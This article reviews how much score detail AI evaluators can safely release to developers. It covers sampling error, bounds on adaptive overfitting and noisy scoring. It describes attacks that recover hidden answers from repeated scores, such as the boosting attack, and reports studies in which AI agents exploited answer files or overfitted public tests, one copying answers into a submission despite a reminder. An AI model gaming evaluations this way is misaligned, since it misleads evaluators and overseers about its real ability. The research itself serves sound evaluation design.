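# How much score detail AI evaluators should disclose to developers who can iterate on their systems

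## What a score tells a developer who can change the system

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone runs an AI system on a set of tasks, marks the results and reports how it did. Very often, the test is run by a body outside the company or laboratory that built the system, such as a government institute, a university, a competition platform or the operator of a public leaderboard. The evaluator is the outside body that runs the test and decides what to report. The developer is whoever can change the system after seeing a result, which now includes AI agents that edit a program, read the new score and edit again without human involvement.

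Many evaluators keep their questions secret so that nobody can prepare for them. A hidden test set contains items that the developer never sees, although the developer may receive scores on them. Each version of a system sent for scoring is a submission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme to keep test data away from models until the test, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, is a little more open. Contestants get the test inputs without the correct answers and send in a list of predictions, as Blum and Hardt explain in *The Ladder* (2015).

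When developers read a score, change their system and resubmit it, the new score gives them a little more information about the hidden test items. Keeping the items secret is therefore enough only if each system is submitted once. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this a slow leak and notes that by 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The same information also helps developers fix real faults, so an evaluator cannot treat all of it as harmful.

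### Sampling error

The finite size of a hidden test set is enough to make its scores imprecise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the test items as random draws from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions. The system's true ability is the share of the pool it would get right. Its score is the share of the test items it got right, and the difference is sampling error.

The standard error gives the typical size of that difference. For items marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true ability and n is the number of items. With p at 70% and 100 items, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a system whose true ability is 70% will score between 61% and 79% on about 95% of tests. Halving the error takes four times as many items. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which is not true when several questions depend on the same passage or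 piece of code. For tests of fewer than a few hundred items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on the usual bell-curve approximation.

### The scale of detail

The table lists ways an evaluator can report the same test run, from least to most detail. Its middle column counts the different reports a developer could receive about one submission on 100 right-or-wrong items, a crude measure of how much each kind of report can reveal.

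| What the evaluator releases | Possible reports | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | Whether the system cleared the bar |
| A grade from A to E | 5 | Roughly how far above or below it stands |
| A score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 21 | Changes of several points |
| The exact score | 101 | Every net gain or loss of a single item |
| A breakdown into five categories of 20 items | About 4 million | Which kind of task is weak |
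| Item-level results | About 10³⁰ | Which items the system failed |
| Transcripts and test content | No fixed limit | What the system did, and what the questions were |

The first four rows show the overall score, the single number or grade that sums up a result, at different levels of precision. One-bit feedback can be a pass or fail result, or it can show only whether a submission beat the best one so far. The middle column jumps at the breakdown, and jumps far more at item-level results.

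*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) sets the same limit on disclosure. In its design for university assignments, students may use AI freely and query a hidden benchmark a limited number of times. The server may return pass or fail, a coarse score band, or a leaderboard position. It should not return hidden inputs, hidden outputs, or the label or error for any single item.

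### Why developers ask for more

A developer that is told only "70%" can't tell why its system missed the other 30%. The system may have failed at one kind of task, misread a formatting instruction, or run out of time. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists feedback to companies among the main benefits of independent evaluation and sees it as a way to make systems safer. That benefit shrinks quickly toward the top of the table, where evaluators disclose less detail.

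Evaluators also make mistakes. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tests models on rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the answer key. If all of those were real errors, they could move a score by more than the standard error of a 100-item test. Scoring rules also cause problems. The built-in scorer of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, compares the final database and the required actions with a reference, but ignores how the agent got there. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies that scorer and three other methods to the same 2,160 episodes to study where their verdicts differ. A developer whose system failed such a test cannot tell from the overall score whether the fault lies in the system or the scorer.

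A developer may lose a contract or miss a launch date because of a poor result, and it needs to inspect that result to contest it. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should give enough information for others to understand and trust a result. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes that piece as a case for maximum transparency, except for sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks, whose release could enable misuse or spoil the test. In the formal account given by *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), each side has a set of facts it wants to keep private and a set it needs from the other, and a problem exists wherever one side needs facts the other wants to keep private. Item-level results present this problem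 because developers need them and evaluators want to keep them private.

### Three ways to a higher score without more ability

Picking lucky variants takes no cleverness. The developer builds several versions, submits them all and keeps whichever scored highest. Some of its lead will be sampling error. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers. They entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' or laboratories' models could fit in the gap between two copies of one system: four models did in fact rank there. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the gap is pure noise, and a developer free to withdraw the lower score could have published the noise as progress. Singh and colleagues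 also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. (Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the twin-model test is simple enough to stand on its own.)

Selection can inflate the top score on a public leaderboard even if no developer intends it, because readers look at the top row. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, when its leaderboard listed 173 models. They estimate that luck inflated the leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Hiding the tasks does not remove this inflation, because it comes from sampling error.

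A developer can deliberately use scores to work out hidden answers. On a test of yes-or-no items where the developer controls each answer, it can flip one answer and resubmit. If the exact score goes up, the new answer is right. Lecture notes by So (2017), *Leaderboards*, describe a less obvious method, following Blum and Hardt. The developer submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each remaining set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages, so the final submission scores well above 50% without any knowledge of the subject. The developer doesn't need to read the questions either, since a program can turn the text of each question into a fixed random answer.

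Repairing only what the test measures is the hardest of the three to recognise, because it looks like honest engineering and partly is. A developer sees a weak result and fixes its cause, but leaves the faults that the test missed. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), an AI agent had to build a small benchmark that would rank models as an established one does. It revised its scoring program until the ranking it could see matched the established one. On fresh responses from the same models, agreement with the established ranking fell and the errors grew. The researchers had also changed how they collected responses, so the agent's fitting is only part of the explanation.

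*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using very detailed disclosure. Three AI systems wrote signal-processing programs with or without access to the evaluator's code and its fixed test cases. Access raised the score by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on new cases with different kinds of signal and noise. On the new cases, one system still gained 0.066, while the other two each did slightly worse than without access. These figures are rough because each configuration had only three runs, but they show that the same disclosure can help one developer improve at the task and another improve only on the test cases. On a packing puzzle, where the scored arrangement is the whole problem, disclosure changed the score by less than 1%.

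Adaptive overfitting is a rise in score on a reused test set that comes from choosing changes in response to earlier scores and does not carry over to fresh items. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) defines it simply as overfitting caused by test set reuse, and found less of it in ordinary competitions than theory allows. The natural check is a fresh test set, made up of new items from the same source on which nobody has yet received a result. Lucky picks and decoded answers lose their advantage on such a set, but narrow repairs may not. If a developer has trained its system to handle one source's style of question, fresh questions from that source will have the same style, and the weakness will appear only in use.

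A lower score on new items does not prove overfitting, because the new items may differ from the old ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) separates the drop caused by fitting the old test from the drop caused by differences between the items, but a developer cannot do this with only one system's scores on the two tests.

### Contamination is a different problem

Contamination means that test items or their answers have entered a model's training data. It can happen without the developer knowing, seeing any scores or making a second submission. The copies need not be exact. A study of *soft contamination* searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for passages that matched test items in meaning but not in wording. It found such near-duplicates for 76% of the items in one programming test and all of the items in another. In controlled experiments, training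 on near-duplicates raised test results by up to 22 points. *The Contamination Paradox* notes that scores rise with the number of copies in the training data, but cites work that found almost no effect in models trained on very large amounts of text for their size. Schaeffer et al. (2026) studied contamination of tests with free-form answers by mixing a mathematics benchmark into web text and training models of several sizes on the result.

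Evaluators need different precautions against contamination and adaptive overfitting. Coarser scores don't prevent contamination, and a developer can overfit using scores alone, even if the test items stay completely secret. The disclosures at the bottom of the table, transcripts and test content, create both problems because developers can train on them directly. Items can also leak without anyone deciding to disclose them. Singh and colleagues point out that when a leaderboard queries a model through its developer's own servers, the developer can collect every prompt. An evaluator that tests a system this way no longer has a hidden test set unless a contract or technical barrier keeps the developer from reading the traffic.

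### Fifty variants at 70%

Luck alone can raise a developer's best score well above the system's true accuracy. Suppose a developer has fifty variants of a system, each of which would get 70% of all possible items right. The evaluator scores every variant on the same 100 hidden items and returns the exact scores. The standard error is 4.6 points. The highest of fifty independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the middle, which here is a little over 10 points, so the best variant should score about 80%. The bell curve is only an approximation with 100 items, but the exact binomial calculation also gives 80%. On a fresh test set, that variant would score 70% on average.

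Much of this inflation comes from the first few variants. The expected best score is nearly 73% with two variants and 77% with ten. Lengthening the test reduces the inflation more than testing fewer variants would. With 1,000 items, the best of fifty variants should score only about 73%.

The calculation assumes that the variants make errors independently, but real variants do not. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, rather than the 62% expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models also often gave the same wrong answer, and did so more often when they came from the same company.

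Shared errors shrink the prize for picking a winner. If a test set contains an unusual number of items that all fifty variants find easy, all fifty scores rise together, and choosing among them gains nothing. Only the part of the luck that differs from one variant to the next is open to selection. In the simplest model, where every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the ten-point inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

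| Correlation between two variants' scores | Expected best score of fifty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.46 | 78% |
| 0.71 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 73% |
| 1 | 70% |

The middle values come from measurements in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026). Across twelve families of related language models, the typical correlation was 0.71, but the figure depends heavily on how it is measured. For one family that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation was 0.90 over all items pooled and 0.46 for the score that would set the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a large test and a small one, and the small one, where the variants differed more, accounted for about 91% of the score's random variation. In the fifty-variant example, an evaluator that looked only at how often the variants agreed would have expected a best score of 73%, when 78% would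 have been more accurate.

The developer here built all fifty variants before receiving any scores. A developer that uses those fifty scores to design a fifty-first variant can push the result further, and Yang and Chen state that their guarantee does not cover that case.

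## Calculating how far repeated scores can mislead

### Where the usual error bar breaks down

A standard error applies to a system that someone chose without knowing how systems had scored on this particular set of items. The fifty-first variant doesn't meet that condition, because the developer designed it after seeing fifty scores on those items. A different draw of items would have produced different scores, and the developer would have built a different system in response.

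The formula can fail completely. On 1,000 yes-or-no items, a developer who flips one answer at a time can reach 100% after about 1,000 submissions. The usual standard error is then zero, even though the developer would do no better than chance on fresh items.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance that a fixed system's score on n items differs from its true ability by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). If the developer fixes k systems in advance, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times that bound, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. On 1,000 items, the margin that holds with 95% certainty grows only from 4.3 points for one system to 5.8 points for the worst of twenty. But as Blum and Hardt point out, the inequality no longer applies to a submission that depends on earlier scores,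 and multiplying by k doesn't fix this.

### The counting bound

Counting the systems that the developer might have built repairs the calculation. Suppose each report takes one of A values, where A is 2 for pass or fail, 5 for a five-grade scale, and 1,001 for the exact score on 1,000 items. The developer picks its first submission before it has any report. Its second submission can depend on the first report, so it is one of at most A systems. The third is one of at most A², and after k reports the developer's final system is one of at most Aᵏ.

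These candidates form a tree with one branch for every possible report. A developer with a settled way of reacting to results has in effect fixed the whole tree before the evaluator draws a single item, although it will only ever walk down one path. (If it makes some choices at random, the argument holds for each way the dice could fall.) Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to every system on the tree, and the chance that any of the final candidates strays by more than ε is at most

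Aᵏ × 2·exp(−2ε²n).

Call the risk that the evaluator is willing to run d. Setting the expression equal to d and solving for ε gives the counting bound. With probability at least 1 − d,

error ≤ √((k ln A + ln(2/d)) / 2n).

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general form. If a bad outcome has probability at most β for every report fixed in advance, its probability when someone reacts to the actual report is at most β times the number of possible reports. For a series of reports, the number of possibilities for each is multiplied together, so the bound also covers reports that differ in detail. For example, nineteen pass-or-fail results and one exact score with 1,001 possible values give 2¹⁹ × 1,001 possibilities.

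For 1,000 items, 20 reports and d = 0.05, ln(2/d) is 3.69 and 2n is 2,000. With pass-or-fail reports, k ln A is 20 × 0.693 = 13.86, so the error is at most √((13.86 + 3.69)/2,000), or 9.4 points. The table gives the other cases, and its last column shows how many reports the evaluator could issue before the bound exceeds 10 points.

| What each report contains | Possible values (A) | Bound after 20 reports | Reports within a 10-point bound |
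|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 points | No limit |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 9 points | 23 |
| A grade from A to E | 5 | 13 points | 10 |
| A score to the nearest 5 points | 21 | 18 points | 5 |
| A whole percentage | 101 | 22 points | 3 |
| The exact score | 1,001 | 27 points | 2 |

Mild rounding lowers the bound only a little. Rounding exact scores to whole percentages removes nine in ten of the possible values but lowers the bound only from 27 to 22 points, because the bound depends on the logarithm of A. An evaluator could get the same reduction by keeping exact scores and issuing 13 reports instead of 20. Using very coarse scores or issuing far fewer reports lowers the bound more. It is 9 points for either twenty pass-or-fail results or two exact scores. Lengthening the test is expensive, because with exact scores it would take about 10,000 items to bring the bound for twenty reports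 down to 10 points.

Short tests can leave the evaluator with no guarantee. Disclosing 50 exact scores on a 100-item test gives an error bound of 108 points, which rules nothing out because a score can't be off by more than 100.

The bound also depends on two assumptions that an evaluator could break without noticing. The first, which the standard error shares, is that the items are independent draws. The second is that the reports are the developer's only source of information about the test set. If someone on the evaluator's staff mentions that the coding tasks went badly, the evaluator should count that remark as another report.

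### The boosting attack

An upper limit matters in practice only if a developer could get near it. Blum and Hardt's boosting attack gets a good part of the way there. The developer submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes the majority vote among them on each question.

A random list gets half the items right on average, with a standard error of 1/(2√n), which is 0.8 points on 4,000 items. The kept lists are the higher-scoring half and average about 0.8 standard errors above 50%, so each is right on any given item with probability ½ + 0.4/√n. The vote adds up these small edges. With about k/2 lists voting, the expected surplus of correct votes on an item grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter in the vote grows only as √k. How often the majority is right depends on the ratio of surplus to scatter, which grows as √k. Since each edge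 is proportional to 1/√n, the gain over 50% is proportional to √(k/n) while k is small compared with n, with a constant of roughly 0.23.

On 4,000 items, this calculation gives the final submission a score of about 56% after 250 random lists, 61% after 1,000 and 71% after 4,000. Simply picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 random lists would give 52.6%.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The final submission's reported score was strongly biased, although it did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding doesn't prevent this. They prove that the gain still grows as √(k/n) even when every reported score is off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 points on 4,000 items. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which would meet this condition on any test of up to ten billion items.

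Rounding does so little because the developer uses only whether a list scored above 50%, so a pass-or-fail report with the pass mark at 50% would work equally well. Reversing the answers of the lists that fell short raises the gain to about 0.32 × √(k/n). Exact scores would let the developer give more weight to the luckier lists, but that only raises the gain to 0.40 × √(k/n). On 1,000 items with 20 submissions, the gains are 4.5 points for pass-or-fail reports and 5.6 points for exact scores. The fall from 27 to 9 points in the table therefore doesn't mean that pass-or-fail reports cut actual overfitting to a third. The table compares the limits on overfitting that the evaluator can guarantee, and pass-or-fail reports may reduce the gain from a particular attack by much less than they reduce those limits.

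One-bit reports protect best when the developer could have guessed the result beforehand. If the pass mark is 70%, every random list fails, and the developer learns nothing from a string of failures. To attack such a test, the developer would have to start with systems that already score close to the mark and mix their answers, which is quite feasible with language models. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, ran a version of this attack in which each submission was a random rule for sending prompts to one of two models, and the final submission was a majority vote among the rules.

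The attack is weaker when items have more than two possible answers. For yes-or-no items, the largest possible gain was already known to be √(k/n), up to a constant factor. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that with m possible answers it is lower by a factor of at least about √m, ignoring logarithms and provided k is no more than about n/m. Their own attack achieves a gain lower by a factor of m, so on a multiple-choice test with four options the largest possible gain is between a quarter and a half of the yes-or-no gain. Tests with free-form answers should be even harder to attack by guessing, but a developer could mix the outputs of two good systems, which turns each item on which they disagree into a choice between two answers.

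### Adding noise to the scores

If the evaluator reports exact scores, the attack forces the number of items, n, to grow as fast as the number of submissions, k, to keep √(k/n) constant. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that if the evaluator adds a separate random amount to each score, n needs to grow only as √k, apart from logarithmic factors. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, improved this bound and compared it with the alternatives. In their notation, α is the largest error that the evaluator will tolerate.

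| Developer and reports | Items needed, up to constants and logarithms | Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems fixed in advance, exact scores | ln k/α² | Twice as many items |
| Systems chosen in response to scores, noisy scores | √k/α² | 10 times as many |
| Systems chosen in response to scores, exact scores | k/α² | 100 times as many |

Research on protecting personal data explains why less accurate reports can produce more accurate conclusions. Differential privacy limits how much any one entry in a dataset can affect what its holder releases. Replacing a single entry would barely change the probability of any possible output. The holder achieves this by adding random noise, and more noise gives stronger protection.

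For an evaluator, the entries are test items. If no single item can noticeably affect the reports, the developer can't fit its system to the peculiarities of those items. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that this protection suits repeated scoring because it survives whatever the developer later does with the reports, and because the losses from successive reports add up predictably.

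The √k comes from how privacy losses add up across reports. Replacing one item changes a score by at most 1/n, so noise of typical size s leaves a privacy loss of about 1/(ns) per report. Over k reports the total grows roughly as √k instead of k, to about √k/(ns). Bassily and colleagues prove that the reports stay within a small multiple of α of the true abilities if both the total privacy loss and the noise are at most about α. Choosing s = α satisfies the noise condition and turns the privacy condition into √k/(nα) ≤ α, or n ≥ √k/α².

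These growth rates leave out the constants, which matter a great deal for a test of ordinary size. One of the 2014 theorems of Dwork and colleagues, which includes explicit constants, requires about 5,300 items and a total privacy loss of at most 0.05 to keep the error within 10 points with 95% certainty. If the evaluator spreads that privacy loss evenly over 20 reports, the standard type of noise moves each score by 7.5 points on average. On a test of the same length, the counting bound is 13 points for 20 exact scores with no noise, and 4 points for 20 pass-or-fail results. So for a few dozen submissions, an evaluator gets a better guarantee from coarse reports than from noisy ones. Noise becomes attractive when there are thousands of submissions, as there may be when an AI agent submits them.

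In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues describe the reusable holdout, which uses noise more sparingly. The developer first measures each new system on a training set from the same source as the hidden test set. The evaluator's program, Thresholdout, then compares that result with the result on the hidden set. If the two are close, the developer receives only a confirmation. If they are far apart, the developer has overfitted to the training set and receives the hidden-set result with noise added. The program can answer a number of queries exponential in n, the size of the hidden set, provided the developer overfits no more than about n² times. An AI evaluator could adopt this method only by releasing a practice set from the same source as the hidden one.

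A second program from the same paper, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden set, such as whether a system's accuracy is above some value. It adds no noise and instead relies on limiting the number of possible answer sequences, which is small when nearly all the answers are the expected one. Suppose an evaluator answers up to 1,000 questions on a 1,000-item test but stops at the second unexpected answer. Only about 500,000 sequences are then possible, and the counting bound is 9 points, the same as for 20 ordinary pass-or-fail reports. The Ladder, which releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, relies on the same counting argument.

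### Why no method does much better in general

Dwork and colleagues' noisy scores can handle on the order of n² adaptive submissions. Their 2014 paper also gives a method for exponentially many, but its running time grows with the number of possible test items, which is astronomical for text prompts. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no method with a practical running time can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to order n². Answering k adaptive questions in practical time therefore requires n to be at least of order √k, the rate that noisy scores already achieve.

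Their proof uses a technique for catching film pirates. A distributor gives each subscriber a slightly different copy of a film, then uses the differences to work out which subscribers supplied an illegal stream. In the proof, the test items correspond to the subscribers and the evaluator's answers to the illegal stream. The questioner chooses questions whose accurate answers gradually reveal which items are in the test set. Once it has identified nearly all of them, it asks a question for which those items are unrepresentative, and the evaluator answers wrongly.

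The result assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. It also assumes that the questioner knows the whole population of possible items and uses encryption to hide what it is asking, which is very different from the situation of a company trying to improve a chatbot. The items must be complex enough that the test set can't cover the possibilities, a condition that text prompts easily meet. Steinke and Ullman show that with still more complex items, the limit holds even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power.

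The limit also applies only to an evaluator that promises an accurate figure for every submission. According to Allouah and Duchi, giving an accurate value for each of k adaptive submissions requires a test set of order √k, while tracking only the best score so far requires order ln k. That advantage disappears if the evaluator must track the best score under many different weightings of several criteria. Some uncertainty remains about how the test set needed to score every submission accurately depends on the tolerated error, α. Bassily and colleagues note that the known lower limit is of order √k/α and their method needs √k/α², a twentyfold difference when α is 5 percentage points.

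### What a worst-case bound does not predict

The counting bound holds for every developer, including one trying to break the test, so it doesn't predict what a typical developer will do. For 20 exact scores on 1,000 items, the bound is 27 points, while the boosting attack with optimal weights gains under 6. Part of the gap arises because the formula treats all 1,001 scores as equally possible, although nearly all of a system's scores would fall within a few points of its true ability. The rest depends on developers' behaviour. Those who submit real systems want them to work, and their variants share errors. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) observes that field evidence is more reassuring than the theory, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the weakness their attack exploits.

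An evaluator can still use the bound to decide how much to report. If an error of up to 9 points would not change any decision based on the result, the evaluator can issue 20 pass-or-fail reports without knowing anything about the developer's motives. If only 2 points are tolerable, the bound doesn't justify reporting even one exact score on 1,000 items, and the evaluator has to rely on a fresh test set or on evidence about how developers behave.

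A large bound also doesn't mean that the developer's work was wasted. A system can gain 10 points of true ability and 3 points of luck in the same round of changes, and the bound applies only to the luck. It doesn't cover narrow repairs, which can work on fresh items from the same source and still fail in use.

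## How much overfitting to expect from developers and AI agents

### What happened when people reused tests for years

For most of the 2010s, machine-learning researchers tuned one system after another against the same few test sets and saw an exact score each time. Under worst-case bounds, this practice can lead to substantial overfitting, but two teams with some members in common measured the overfitting in 2019 and found very little.

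The larger study used Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly splits the test items into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it is in. They see their public score throughout the competition but their private score only when it ends. They can't adapt a system to scores they haven't seen, so the public score minus the private score estimates adaptive overfitting, give or take sampling error.

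Roelofs and colleagues collected 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 that used plain accuracy as the score, private scores closely matched public scores. The organisers of the remaining one confirmed that its public and private items were not comparable random samples. A speech-recognition competition received 24,263 submissions, scored on 3,171 public items, and its leading submissions did about a point better on the private items than on the public ones. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the leading submissions did about a point worse on the private items.

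A stricter check did find signs of overfitting. For the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the items would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Improbably large gaps were generally more common than chance would predict, especially among the top tenth of submissions by public score and least among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But on a test with tens of thousands of items, even a gap of a fraction of a point is unlikely to arise by chance, so the overfitting may be real but too small to change anyone's decision.

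Two more competitions stood out when the team looked only at the leading submissions. One had about 4,000 test items, but they were all brain recordings from the same seven people, so they were far from independent. The other had only 90 public items, which gave a standard error of nearly 5 points. These exceptions matter to AI evaluators because their tests often have a few hundred items or fewer, while three of the four busiest Kaggle competitions had more than 50,000 public items.

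*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more sceptical about the same platform and concludes that contestants can easily overfit to a public leaderboard. Some of its examples are the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. Because they were chosen for their large gaps, they show that such gaps occur but not how often.

### Two famous tests rebuilt from scratch

The other 2019 study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined two image-recognition tests that researchers had worked on for almost ten years. In CIFAR-10, systems sort small pictures into ten classes, and in ImageNet they sort photographs into 1,000. Neither test had an unused half to compare against, so the team made new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images, respectively. To match the originals, they used the same image sources and labelling instructions, and took the ImageNet photographs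 from a similar period.

Every system did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows some of the systems, oldest methods first.

| Test | System | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | A standard ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best system tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
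| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best system tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The newest systems lost the least accuracy, even though they built on the most rounds of tuning against the original images, which suggests that tuning didn't cause the drop. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images went with 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. Fisher vectors, a method from before the deep-learning era, lost about as much on ImageNet as the best network of 2018. The team therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images. In support of this, when they built a version from only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original level.

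This reasoning can't rule out overfitting that inflated every system's score by the same amount, since that would lower the whole line without changing its slope. It also supports claims about rankings better than claims about scores. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes both 2019 studies as evidence that the order of systems carries over to new data. That is enough for someone choosing between two image classifiers, but an evaluator with a pass mark of 80% needs the scores to carry over too, because the best ImageNet system would have passed on the old images and failed on the new ones.

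### Why the damage was so small

Researchers have proposed three explanations, and an AI evaluator can rely on some of them more than others.

One reason to expect less overfitting is that models can share errors, as Mania and colleagues found with image classifiers. The models' scores then differ less by chance, so a developer who picks the best one gains less from luck. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that something similar happened on Kaggle, where many contestants train their models with the same few software libraries, so that thousands of submissions are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Shared errors should also limit overfitting among variants of one language model. They may limit it less for an agent that rewrites a program from top to bottom, because its variants can differ more.

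Another possible explanation is the number of possible answers. Feldman and colleagues proved that having m possible answers reduces overfitting by a factor of at least about √m, which is about 3 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet it would be about 30, but the proof covers only about n/m submissions. With ImageNet's 50,000 reused images, that is 50 submissions, a number researchers passed long ago. This explanation also can't account for the two-class Kaggle competitions, and it doesn't help an evaluator whose items have yes-or-no answers.

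The last explanation is that people make limited use of feedback. The boosting attack works only if the developer keeps a record of every submission and combines them all at the end. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe two more ordinary kinds of developer. One gives older results less weight than recent ones. The other forms a view early and changes it less and less as results arrive. For both, they prove error bounds between the bound for systems fixed in advance and the worst-case bound, depending on how strong the habit is.

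An AI agent might have neither habit. Many automated systems store every program they have tried, along with its score, and draw on all of them when writing the next one. The explanation that best fits human developers is therefore the least safe to apply to agents.

### Agents with the answers within reach

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a small prediction task based on census data. The data included 600 examples for training, 200 for a public score and 200 that the agents never saw. For up to ten rounds, the agent wrote a program, and a simulated user told it the public score and asked for a higher score. In all ten runs the public score reached 100%, while accuracy on the hidden examples averaged about 81%.

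That 19-point gap arose because the agents used the correct answers, which were in the file of public examples, and not because they received repeated scores. GPT-5.4 first used the answers after 1.4 rounds on average and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6. An agent could not have worked out from a handful of scores which 38 of 200 answers to correct. The experiment shows how quickly a score loses its meaning when the developer can open the answer file, but it doesn't estimate how much overfitting to expect when the evaluator keeps the answers and releases only scores.

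The main experiment used 34 tasks from past Kaggle competitions, 13 agents and up to 30 rounds, again with the public answers in the agent's workspace. Chen and colleagues counted 403 runs out of 1,326 in which the agent exploited those answers (their conclusion gives 462). Llama 3.3 70B never did, while GPT-5.4 did in 97% of runs. Agents that did better on the hidden examples also tended to exploit the answers more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a newer or stronger agent won't exploit the answers because an older or weaker one didn't.

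The user's wording made a large difference. By the fifth round, the agent had exploited the answers in a quarter of runs when the user politely asked for another clean improvement, and in three-quarters when the user demanded that it push harder and beat the current best. The harsher demands didn't produce better hidden results. When the user swore at the agent, the share was 42%, so exploitation doesn't simply rise with pressure, though each of these settings had only 12 runs.

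An explicit ban prevented most exploitation. Under the standard demanding prompt, all 12 runs exploited the answers. A reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test reduced the number to 9, and a ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 1. In one of the runs with the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but then copied them into its submission, which scored 1.00 on the public test and 0.01 on the hidden one.

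### Agents that see only their scores

Evolutionary coding agents are closer to the kind of developer that theorists worry about. Such an agent keeps a collection of programs, has a language model alter one of them, scores the result, and starts the next round from the best programs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded four such agents on ten problems from AtCoder, a programming contest platform. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used public scores to guide the search. The researchers then scored each new best program from the run on the private tests that AtCoder uses for judging.

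This comparison was possible for 30 runs. In 9 of them, the public and private scores both rose. In 12, the private score didn't change. In the other 9, the private score fell while the public score rose, the pattern expected from overfitting. Most of those losses were small, a few of them only one or three points on AtCoder's rating scale, but three were large, at 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The largest private gains were about the same size as the large losses. On one problem, the agent OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points while another agent, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610.

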